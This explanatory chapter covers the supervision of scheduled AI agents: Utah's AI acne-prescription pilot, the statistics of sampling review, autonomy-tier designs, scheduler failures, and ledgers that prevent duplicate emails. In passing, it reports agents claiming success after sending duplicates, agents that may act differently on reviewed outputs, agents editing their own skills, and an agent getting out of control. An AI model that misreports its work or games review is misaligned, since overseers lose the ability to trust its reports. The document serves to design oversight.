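HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes software that chooses among eight creams and gels after patients scan their face with an app and enter their medical history. Utah waived its requirement that a licensed person write the prescription. The Pulse of NH's *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (2026) quotes Nolla's description of the stages.

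| Patients | What physicians review | When they review it |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, by two physicians independently | Before it reaches the patient |
| Next 400 | Every prescription | Afterwards, at least once a week |
| All later patients | A 10% sample, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect | Once a month |

The first stage is draft-first mode. The second stage is already unattended operation, because a patient may use the wrong cream for a week before a physician sees the case. This risk is easier to accept for acne than for most conditions. Nolla's chief executive told reporters that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and pharmacies sell some of the drugs without a prescription.

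To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the AI must not miss any "hard stop", a case it must pass to a physician because the patient doesn't qualify for the drug.

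These conditions are stricter than most companies' rules for office agents, but 100 patients are too few to prove much. If each patient gets one prescription and physicians disagree with five of them, the true disagreement rate could still be about 10%. The evidence on hard stops may be weaker still. If only ten of the 100 patients have a condition that should stop the prescription, an AI that misses a quarter of such cases could plausibly catch all ten. The physicians also see the AI's choice when they review it, which probably raises agreement.

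Utah's earlier pilot uses an AI from Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. The state's medical licensing board complained that nobody had consulted it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI generally agreed with physicians during the first five months, but the sample was small and the data came from Doctronic's own physicians. Doctors were still checking every case then. HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews for Nolla. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, doubts that any AI can meet the standard for practicing medicine alone.

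Nolla remains accountable when physicians review less. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the service. It also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm to patients. The agreement lasts 12 months and is not a state endorsement.

### What a 10% sample misses

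Suppose 2% of an agent's outputs contain a fault and a reviewer reads a random 10% of all outputs. Each faulty output has a 90% chance of going unread. Whether the reviewer discovers the problem at all depends on the sample size, because a sample of *n* outputs has a 0.98^*n* chance of containing no faulty ones.

| Outputs in a month | Outputs in the sample | Chance of finding no fault | Same, if the reviewer notices 70% of faults |
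|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 90% | 93% |
| 100 | 10 | 82% | 87% |
| 500 | 50 | 36% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 13% | 24% |
| 1,500 | 150 | 5% | 12% |

A service that writes 1,000 prescriptions a month would probably discover the fault in its first month of sampling. But the Monday task sends only about 52 reminders a month, so a 10% sample would miss the fault in nine months out of ten. Over a year, the reviewer would check 62 emails and still have a 29% chance of never seeing a faulty one.

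A 95% chance of finding the fault requires 149 sampled outputs, the same number of clean runs that supports a 2% limit on the failure rate. Sampling 10% of the Monday task's outputs would take almost two and a half years to reach that number. A percentage is therefore a poor way to set the sample size for a small task. The manager could read half of the 12 emails every week and reach 149 in about six months, or keep reading all of them.

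Sampling also finds faults late. On average, nine faulty outputs go out unread before one is sampled. That may be acceptable if the fault is a wrong figure in an internal summary, but not if each output discloses another customer's price.

Nolla's rule that a physician must see every escalation and side effect makes better use of the reviewer's time, because faults are more common among such cases. The manager could likewise read every email to a customer who complained that week, every email that bounced and every one that drew an angry reply. A random sample is still necessary, because targeted review reveals little about how often ordinary emails go wrong, and some faults never produce a complaint. The selection should also happen after the run, so that the agent can't behave differently on the outputs somebody will read.

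### When a task should go back to supervision

Permission to run alone rests on a record from a particular agent doing particular work. Several changes make that record out of date.

| Change | What the old record no longer covers | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | How the agent reads messages and makes choices | Rerun past Mondays on copies, then supervise all three outputs again |
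| Edited instructions | Every output that the edit could affect | Supervise those outputs again |
| A new connector or tool | Actions the agent could not take before | Require approval for each use of the new tool |
| Different inputs | Kinds of cases that the earlier runs did not contain | Review the new cases and let the familiar ones continue |
| An incident | The estimate that errors are rare or cheap | Withdraw permission first, then investigate |

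The first two can happen without anyone at the company deciding on them. A Codex user can leave a task's model on the default setting, and the default may later change. One of OpenAI's example automations has the agent read the past day's sessions and improve its own saved skills where it had trouble. Other tasks may rely on those skills, so the instructions for those tasks can change overnight. A company that allows this should at least have the agent propose the edits as drafts.

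Returning everything to supervision after every small edit would be excessive. Correcting a typo in the summary's heading, for example, is no reason to supervise the reminders again. But people who edit instructions tend to underestimate the effects of a change, so a replay on old Mondays is a sensible minimum even for small edits. In the AWS design, any change to the prompt, configuration or tool definitions starts automatic tests. These include attempts to trick the agent into leaking data, and a single unauthorized tool call in those tests blocks the new version.

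After an incident, restricting the agent quickly matters more than judging it fairly. A week of unnecessary supervision takes perhaps half an hour of the manager's time, while another bad batch could lose a customer. AWS includes an emergency stop that refuses all tool calls, usually within seconds. *The Digital Apprentice* lowers an agent's tier without waiting for a person's permission.

### Two designs for adjusting autonomy

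AWS scores an agent from 0 to 100 over a window of its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25%, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%. Every agent starts in a read-only tier. The next tier starts at 41 and lets the agent write, with human approval for high-risk actions. From 71 it can act while people review anomalies, and from 91 it has full access and is only audited afterward. To be promoted, an agent must score five points above the start of the new tier throughout the window, which keeps an agent near a boundary from moving back and forth. An agent is demoted immediately if its safety score falls below a separate minimum.

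An agent with an accuracy score of 84 can still reach 96 overall, enough for full access, if it has perfect marks for everything else. If the accuracy score is the percentage of actions done correctly, that agent gets about one action in six wrong. The fifty-action window is also short. The Monday task makes about 200 tool calls a run, so an agent could fill the window four times in one morning, mostly by reading rows. Because a single score covers every kind of action, reading rows carefully could help the agent earn permission to send emails.

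AWS also counts operators' rejections in its safety score, so if they reject 30% of proposed actions, the score can't exceed 70. This check is useful while people are approving actions. In the top tier there are hardly any proposals left to reject, so the company has to rely on audits and invented cases instead.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, from November 2026, proposes that an agent keep its authority only while the evidence supporting that authority is valid and applies to present conditions. A genuine test result can stop being relevant. The owner sets the agent's maximum authority, and the system can separately tighten limits within it, such as those on spending, access to resources or acting without approval.

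The two designs differ when circumstances change but the agent stays the same. For example, a company might buy a competitor, leaving half its customers with two contracts. Under the AWS design, the agent keeps its tier until errors or unusual behavior lower its score. Under the November proposal, the system could withdraw permission before the first wrong email, because the agent's record came from customers with one contract. But this works only if someone has already documented that the record depends on customers having one contract, and the system detects the change. People rarely list all such assumptions in advance, so a score based on actual results remains useful.

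The November proposal also covers actions already in a queue. Each approval carries a version number, and the current number goes up whenever the agent's authority changes. Suppose the reminders are approved at 8:00 and due to go out at 10:00, but at 9:00 the manager finds a misread column and withdraws permission. At 10:00 the sending program compares the numbers, finds that the approvals are out of date and does not send the reminders. A system that checked permission only at 8:00 would send all 12.

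AWS describes an architecture but reports no results from its use. In controlled tests with a trading agent and a simulated broker, the November proposal's software withdrew authority and rejected outdated approvals as intended. Neither source offers field evidence on whether agents under its rules cause less harm than agents with narrow permissions, a cap and a weekly check of outcomes, or on how often its rules would needlessly send a sound task back to supervision.

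## When the schedule depends on a running computer

Caps, logs and outcome checks only help if the run takes place. If the Monday task runs on the account manager's laptop and the laptop is closed at 8:00, the agent makes no mistakes and the log shows no errors, but no customer gets a reminder. Scheduled runs fail in five ways that have little to do with the agent's judgment:

- A missed run never starts.
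- A late run starts after its scheduled time, sometimes when the result is no longer useful.
- A duplicated run repeats work that another run has already done, such as sending a reminder.
- A stalled run starts and then waits, usually for someone to answer an approval prompt.
- An incomplete run ends with some of its work undone, perhaps because it couldn't open the tracker.

Fixing one of these problems can cause another. Starting a missed run later makes it late, and restarting a stalled run may email some customers twice.

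A local scheduler starts runs on the user's computer, which must be awake. A cloud scheduler uses a provider's servers, so runs start even when the user's computer is asleep or off.

### How a local scheduler handles a missed run

Anthropic's desktop app has a local scheduler for Claude Code. While the app is open, it checks the schedule every minute and starts a new session for each task that is due. Every task has a fixed delay of a few minutes to spread the load on Anthropic's servers, so the Monday task might always start at 8:04. If the computer is asleep at the scheduled time, the scheduler skips the run. A setting keeps an idle computer awake, but closing the lid still puts it to sleep.

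When the app starts or the computer wakes, the scheduler checks each task for runs missed in the past seven days. If it finds any, the scheduler starts one catch-up run for the most recent missed time and discards the rest. Anthropic warns that a 9:00 task can therefore run at 23:00, and that a daily task that missed six days runs only once.

The seven-day limit doesn't stop a weekly task from catching up, because its latest missed time is never more than a week old. But a monthly task due on the 1st gets no catch-up run if the laptop stays closed until the 9th. A weekly task can also run twice in quick succession. If the manager's laptop is closed from Monday morning until Sunday at 20:00, Monday's missed run starts then and the next regular run follows 12 hours later.

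A late run may also happen under conditions the company didn't plan for. If the manager meant to watch the emails go out at 8:00 and the run starts at 23:00, a supervised run can become an unattended one. A catch-up run at 10:30 edits the tracker while the sales team is using it, so a wrong status may no longer be easy to undo. If a task relies on the organization's default model, a catch-up run that starts as the app opens may use the account's own default instead. Choosing a model explicitly for the task should avoid this.

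Some runs start on time and then stall on an approval prompt that no standing approval covers. The scheduler skips a run if the previous one is still in progress. If a run waiting for an answer counts as in progress, an hourly task that stalls at 9:00 and gets its answer at 16:30 misses the next seven runs. The task's history shows each skipped run and the reason. The scheduler can also skip a run because other scheduled tasks are already running, so it helps to spread out tasks that are all due at 8:00.

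### How often a laptop misses a run

Suppose a task is scheduled for 8:00 every working day on a laptop that is awake at that time on 90% of days. If the days are independent, the chance of no missed runs in a month of 22 working days is 0.9^22, or about 10%. On average, the task misses 2.2 runs a month. For a 90% chance of no missed runs in a month, the laptop would need to be awake at 8:00 on about 99.5% of days.

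For the weekly Monday task, the same laptop misses about five runs a year, and the chance of a full year without a miss is 0.4%. These misses occur no matter how good the agent is. A company that has spent more than a year building up 59 clean runs could easily lose more reminders because the laptop was closed than because the agent made errors.

Real absences cluster, because people take holidays and fall ill for days at a time. A manager who takes five weeks off a year and opens the laptop on all other working days also misses about 10% of runs. Most months have no misses, but a week's holiday means five missed daily runs in a row, and the single catch-up run replaces only one.

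### What a late run reads

A catch-up run can finish without errors and still leave out most of what happened during the gap. Suppose an agent writes a briefing every day at 9:00 from "the last 24 hours" of email. It runs on Monday, but the laptop is closed from that afternoon until Friday at 14:00. The catch-up run on Friday reads everything since Thursday at 14:00, so no briefing covers the 77 hours from Monday at 9:00 to Thursday at 14:00. The next run, on Saturday at 9:00, reads everything since Friday at 9:00 and repeats five hours that the catch-up run already covered.

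An instruction to cover the last 24 hours can lose messages even on a laptop that never sleeps. If a 9:00 briefing runs only on weekdays, Monday's run goes back to Sunday at 9:00 and misses the 48 hours before that every week. Two of OpenAI's sample prompts for Codex automations use a 24-hour window. Anthropic describes example tasks that instead read whatever has appeared since the last run. This avoids both gaps and overlaps, provided the agent can find out when the last run was.

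The usual solution is to store a time. Each run reads everything from the stored time up to its own start, produces its outputs, and then saves its start time as the new stored value. In the example, Friday's run would cover all 101 hours since Monday at 9:00, and Saturday's would cover the time since Friday at 14:00. Each run should save its start time because saving its end time could skip messages that arrive while the agent is working. It should save this time last so that, if it crashes halfway, the next run covers the same period again.

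The stored time has to be somewhere the next run can read it. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces instructions for an agent to keep the times of its last email and calendar checks in a small file. An agent's memory feature may not work for this. In Hermes Agent, a system described in *Channel Fracture* (2026), scheduled runs have no access to memory, so any attempt to write to it fails. For the Monday task, a cell in the shared tracker would be enough.

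A long gap also makes the next run unusually large. After three weeks without a run, the agent has to read three weeks of email at once. Summer Yue's agent got out of control on an inbox much bigger than the one Yue had tested it on. Limiting how much the agent reads in each run, and leaving the rest for a later run, reduces that risk.

The reminders in the Monday task are less fragile than the briefing because they depend on the state of the spreadsheet. Each contract appears on at least four Mondays in the 30 days before it expires. If the company misses one Monday, a customer who would have had between 24 and 30 days' notice gets between 17 and 23 instead. But unless the company records who has already had a reminder, the same customer could get four.

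### What cloud schedulers solve, and what they don't

Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* recommends its cloud tasks for work that should run reliably without the user's machine, since they run even when the laptop is closed. But each run starts from a fresh copy of a code repository and can't access files on the laptop. If the customer spreadsheet is on the manager's laptop, the company has to move it to an online service before a cloud task can use it.

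Cloud runs can also be late. A task set for exactly 9:00 may start several minutes after the hour, so Anthropic suggests picking a time such as 9:07. Time zones can cause longer delays. Preset schedules use local time, but plain custom ones use UTC, the international reference time. A manager in Berlin who enters 8:00 in a plain custom schedule gets a run at 9:00 in winter and 10:00 in summer, after the sales team has started using the tracker.

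A cloud task can also stop altogether. If the user's GitHub connection has expired when a run is due, Anthropic's scheduler skips runs for up to 72 hours and then turns the task off. Reconnecting after that doesn't turn it back on. For a weekly task that works on code, one missed run may therefore be the only warning. Pausing the subscription also pauses tasks until the user turns them back on.

During 2026, Anthropic moved Cowork's tasks off users' computers. The tasks originally ran only while the desktop app was open and the computer was awake, according to TechRadar's *Claude Cowork can now handle all your recurring work tasks*. Ahmed's *Claude Cowork Mobile* (2026) dates the cloud update to July 7. By late 2026, tasks created on users' computers moved to the cloud automatically for people on individual plans and for organizations that had turned on Cowork in the cloud.

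Cowork users can still accidentally tie a task to their computer. According to Anthropic, choosing a local folder turns on a setting called "Require this computer", and the task then runs only while the computer is awake and the app is open. Without that setting, the session continues when the app is closed, but Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* says it can't reach local files, local tool servers or the user's browser. If the computer is asleep or the app is closed, a task that needs a local file will therefore miss its run with the setting on, or risk finishing without the file with the setting off.

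OpenAI's products differ in the same way. Codex automations that belong to a project run only while the app is open and the project is on disk, and OpenAI advises people who run Codex locally to keep their laptops awake. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks run on OpenAI's servers, as Android Authority's *I automated my day with ChatGPT Scheduled Tasks* describes. Paying users can schedule them up to once an hour, while free users can schedule them only once a day, within a broad window such as the morning.

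The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant* reported in June 2026 that ChatGPT tasks pause automatically if the user becomes inactive. OpenAI says archiving or deleting a task's chat can also pause the task. Pausing for inactivity saves computing on forgotten tasks, but it could also stop a task that works so well that its owner no longer opens it.

| Scheduler | Does it need the user's computer? | How it can miss or lose runs |
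|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, desktop tasks | Yes, awake and with the app open | Sleep, a closed app, or another run still in progress |
| Claude Code, tasks within a session | Yes, with the session open | The session ends, or the task expires after seven days |
| Claude Code, cloud tasks | No | The GitHub connection expires, or the subscription is paused |
| Claude Cowork | Only if the task uses a local folder | The app is closed or the computer is asleep, for tasks that need them |
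| Codex, project automations | Yes, with the app running | The app is closed, or the project is not on disk |
| ChatGPT scheduled tasks | No | The user is inactive, or someone deletes the chat |

Tasks scheduled within a Claude Code session are unsuitable for weekly work. They run one last time seven days after they are created and then delete themselves, so a task set for every Monday might run only once or twice.

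### Cron and its successors

Cron, the traditional Unix scheduler, checks every minute for jobs due in that minute, according to its manual page, *cron(8)*. It doesn't track what it has launched, so it never makes up a run missed while the computer was off. The version described there does handle small clock changes. When clocks go forward an hour, it immediately runs the daily and weekly jobs that fell in the missing hour, and when they go back, it avoids running them twice.

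Anacron is meant for computers that are not always on. According to *anacron(8)*, it keeps the date of each job's last run in a file and starts the job once a set number of days has passed. If a weekly job is due on Monday but the laptop stays off until Wednesday, the job runs on Wednesday. The next run is then due the following Wednesday, so the schedule can drift. Anacron also locks each active job so that another copy of anacron can't start it at the same time.

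Many Linux systems use systemd, which manages background services and has its own timers. The manual page *systemd.timer(5)* describes a setting called Persistent, off by default, that stores the last trigger time on disk. With this setting on, a job missed while the computer was off starts when the timer is next active. Systemd can also wake a sleeping computer for a job if the hardware allows it, and it doesn't start a second copy of a service that is already running. Similarly, a Mac that sleeps through several scheduled times runs the job once when it wakes, according to Apple's manual as quoted in *MacOS launchd plist StartInterval and StartCalendarInterval examples*.

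Anthropic's desktop scheduler follows the old convention of running a task once to catch up, however many runs were missed. This suits backups and cleanup, where one run does the work of all the missed ones. It doesn't suit a briefing that covers a fixed 24-hour window, because each missed run would have read different messages.

Systemd records when it triggered a job, and anacron records the date after the command exits, whether or not the job did what its owner wanted. Neither record reliably gives the time of the last completed run, so the task has to save that time itself after its outputs are finished.

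A computer that is on every day can still miss a job. The systemd manual describes laptops that make weekly backups after a random delay of up to five days, to spread the load on the backup server. If one laptop gets a four-day delay and its owner restarts it more often than every four days, the delay begins again each time and the backup never runs. With a newer setting, restarts don't reset the delay.

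*The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026) describes Hive, a system for running coding agents. Agents that managed their own schedules sometimes stopped without warning or waited for input. The developer moved scheduling into systemd, added a health check that kills and restarts stalled agents, and reports that this eliminated the failures. Restarting is safe for much coding work, but an agent restarted after sending half of its emails needs a way to determine which ones it sent.

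### Skipping a run or doing it twice

If a scheduler crashes while starting a job, it may be unable to determine whether the job started. It can leave the job alone and risk skipping a run, or start it again and risk running it twice. Google generally favors skipping in its internal scheduler, according to Davidovič's *Distributed Periodic Scheduling with Cron*, a chapter in Google's book on site reliability. A job's owner can usually recover from a skipped launch, but can't recall a newsletter that was sent twice.

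Davidovič says a cleanup job that runs every five minutes can skip a launch, but a monthly payroll job shouldn't. The scheduler can't distinguish between these kinds of jobs, so Google chose skipping as the safer default and expects owners to monitor their own jobs.

Google also reduces how often it's unclear whether a job was launched. It runs several copies of the scheduler, and only one, the leader, launches jobs. Before each launch, the leader notifies the other copies and waits for a majority to confirm. It notifies them again after the launch. If the leader fails between the two notifications, its replacement looks for the job under a name that includes the scheduled time. Without the time in the name, a finished job could look like an earlier launch, and the replacement could start it again.

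Google Cloud's commercial scheduler takes the opposite approach and promises "at least once" delivery, which means that each scheduled run happens but may occasionally happen more than once. Google tells customers to make their jobs idempotent, so that running them twice has the same effect as running them once. Updating a tracker row to "reminder sent" meets that requirement, but sending the reminder doesn't, because a repeated run would send it again.

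Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, also promises at-least-once delivery in its scheduler for agents. According to *Scheduled tasks*, a late run happens once, for the time originally intended, and the scheduler does not make up earlier runs. A task written as code receives its scheduled time and two identifiers, an occurrence key and an idempotency key. The code can save a key when it does the work and stop if it receives the same key again.

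An idempotency key is a label that a program attaches to a request so that a service can recognize a repeat. When a payment service receives a second charge request with the same key, it returns the result of the first instead of charging the customer again.

### Why checking first is not enough

An agent can also duplicate an action within a single run. If the connection times out while it is sending an email, the email may or may not have been sent. The agent could check the sent folder and resend only if the email isn't there. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how well this works across nine recent models and six simulated services, in 25,930 trials with deliberately introduced faults.

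Checking worked when only the confirmation was missing. In those cases, the strongest models, told to do everything exactly once, duplicated the action in 0.5% of trials, compared with 18% for weaker models. But the same strong models created a duplicate in 56% of trials when the original request was still on its way, and in 74% when the network delivered a request twice.

Suppose one email request has been lost and another will arrive in an hour. During that hour, neither email appears in the sent folder, so even an agent with a better model can't tell them apart. If it eventually resends the lost email, it will also resend the delayed one, and that customer will get two copies. Waiting helps only if someone knows the longest possible delay. An idempotency key solves the problem because the service ignores whichever copy arrives second.

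When every service accepted a key, the share of trials with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%, since agents nearly always used the keys. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried. In 90% of the trials with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so its report would rarely reveal the second email. Li introduced the faults on purpose, so these figures don't measure how often duplicates occur in ordinary use.

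The choice of key matters too. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time period. This works when a program repeats an identical request. In the Monday task, however, the key changes if the agent words the reminder differently in a second run, as it may, or if a catch-up run on Tuesday falls in a different time period.

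Each reminder's key should therefore identify the email's purpose and leave out its wording and the time of the run. "Contract 4182, expiring January 4, 30-day reminder" stays the same however often the agent runs. Adding the scheduled date, as Google does for its jobs, would stop the December 7 run from emailing the customer twice but would let the December 14 run send another reminder.

### A ledger of sent emails

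Many email tools don't accept idempotency keys. The one in Li's simulation doesn't, and a message takes two minutes to appear in its sent folder. The company can keep its own record instead, a ledger with one row per reminder. Before each email, the sending program does the following:

1. It tries to add a row with the reminder's key and the status "sending". If a row with that key already exists, it doesn't send the email.
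2. It sends the email.
3. When the email service confirms, it changes the status to "sent".

Suppose the agent has 12 reminders to send and somebody closes the laptop partway through. The ledger has five rows marked "sent" and one marked "sending". When the manager starts the task again at 10:00, the program skips those six customers and sends the other six emails. Nobody knows whether the email marked "sending" went out, so the program puts that customer on a list for the manager, who can check the sent folder.

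This design risks skipping an email rather than sending it twice, in line with Google's choice. If the program added the row only after sending, a crash between the two steps would leave no record of the email, and the next run would send it again. The ledger also has to reject a second row with the same key, which databases can enforce. Otherwise, two overlapping runs might both check the ledger, find no row and send the email.

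The program that sends the email should do this checking, because an agent may misread the ledger or forget to check it. The ledger covers only emails sent through that program, so if a colleague writes to a customer by hand while the laptop is closed, the catch-up run will send a second reminder unless somebody adds a row.

### Which runs to catch up

Whether to catch up on a missed run depends on the task. *Handle missed and randomized runs*, a lesson on Linux timers, recommends always catching up on a missed backup, but probably not letting a billing job start unexpectedly after downtime. The table extends that distinction to common agent tasks.

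| Task | After a missed run | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Daily briefing | Run once if it is still useful that day; otherwise let the next briefing cover the gap | The time of the last completed run |
| Polling, such as checking a web page every hour | Skip it and wait for the next check | A saved copy of the last known state |
| Invoices | List every missed billing period and let a person release the invoices | One key per customer and billing period |
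| Renewal reminders | Run late during working hours; outside them, save drafts | The ledger of sent emails |

A briefing that arrives at 23:00 is rarely useful. Anthropic suggests writing a cutoff into the prompt so that, for example, a code review that starts after 17:00 only posts a note of what it missed. A skipped run must not update the saved last-run time, or the next morning's briefing will leave out the day that was skipped.

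Polling usually needs no catch-up, because the next check is at most an hour away. But skipped checks can miss short-lived events, such as a drop in ticket prices that begins and ends while the laptop is asleep.

A single catch-up run can do the most damage when the task is invoicing. If the task misses both October and November, one run may bill customers only for November, leaving October unbilled until somebody notices. Running both months automatically is also risky, because a colleague may have already sent October's invoices by hand. A person should compare the list of invoices with what customers have already received.

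The company could enforce the time limit for reminders in the sending program as well as in the prompt. The program would send emails between 8:00 and 17:00 and save them as drafts at other times. A run that started at 23:00 would still do its reading and writing, and the manager would find the drafts in the morning.

### An alarm for a run that doesn't report

Most alerts are triggered by an event such as an error, but a missed run produces nothing, so the company has to check for missing reports. Each run can send two short messages to a monitoring service, one when it starts and one after it has finished its outputs. Both include the scheduled time, and the second also gives the number of reminders due and the number sent. The service raises an alarm if either message doesn't arrive when expected.

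The two messages are enough to tell the five failures apart. If neither arrives, the company has probably missed the run. A starting message without a finishing one points to a stall or a crash. If the finishing message arrives after the deadline, the run was late. Two starting messages for the same scheduled time suggest a duplicate. If the run reports 12 reminders due and 11 sent, it was incomplete. The agent could report the wrong numbers, so they should come from the ledger and the spreadsheet.

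The deadline has to allow for normal delays. If the Monday task usually starts by 8:10 and takes about 15 minutes, an alarm at 8:45 leaves some margin and still gives the manager most of the day to send the reminders. On a laptop that is awake on 90% of mornings, the alarm would go off about five times a year. A daily task on the same laptop would set it off more than twice a month, and at that rate moving the task to a cloud scheduler is better than relying on an alarm.

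Tasks that report only when they find something most need a regular confirmation that they are still running. In Android Authority's test, ChatGPT watched a software project for security updates and sent nothing for several days, until a major patch appeared. To the user, a paused task would have looked the same during those days. A weekly status message would let the user tell the difference.

The monitor has to run on a different computer, since a sleeping laptop can't send an alert. The 8:30 outcome check can also serve as the alarm, but only if it doesn't run on the laptop. The alarm should reach somebody besides the account manager, because a closed laptop on a Monday morning often means the manager is away.
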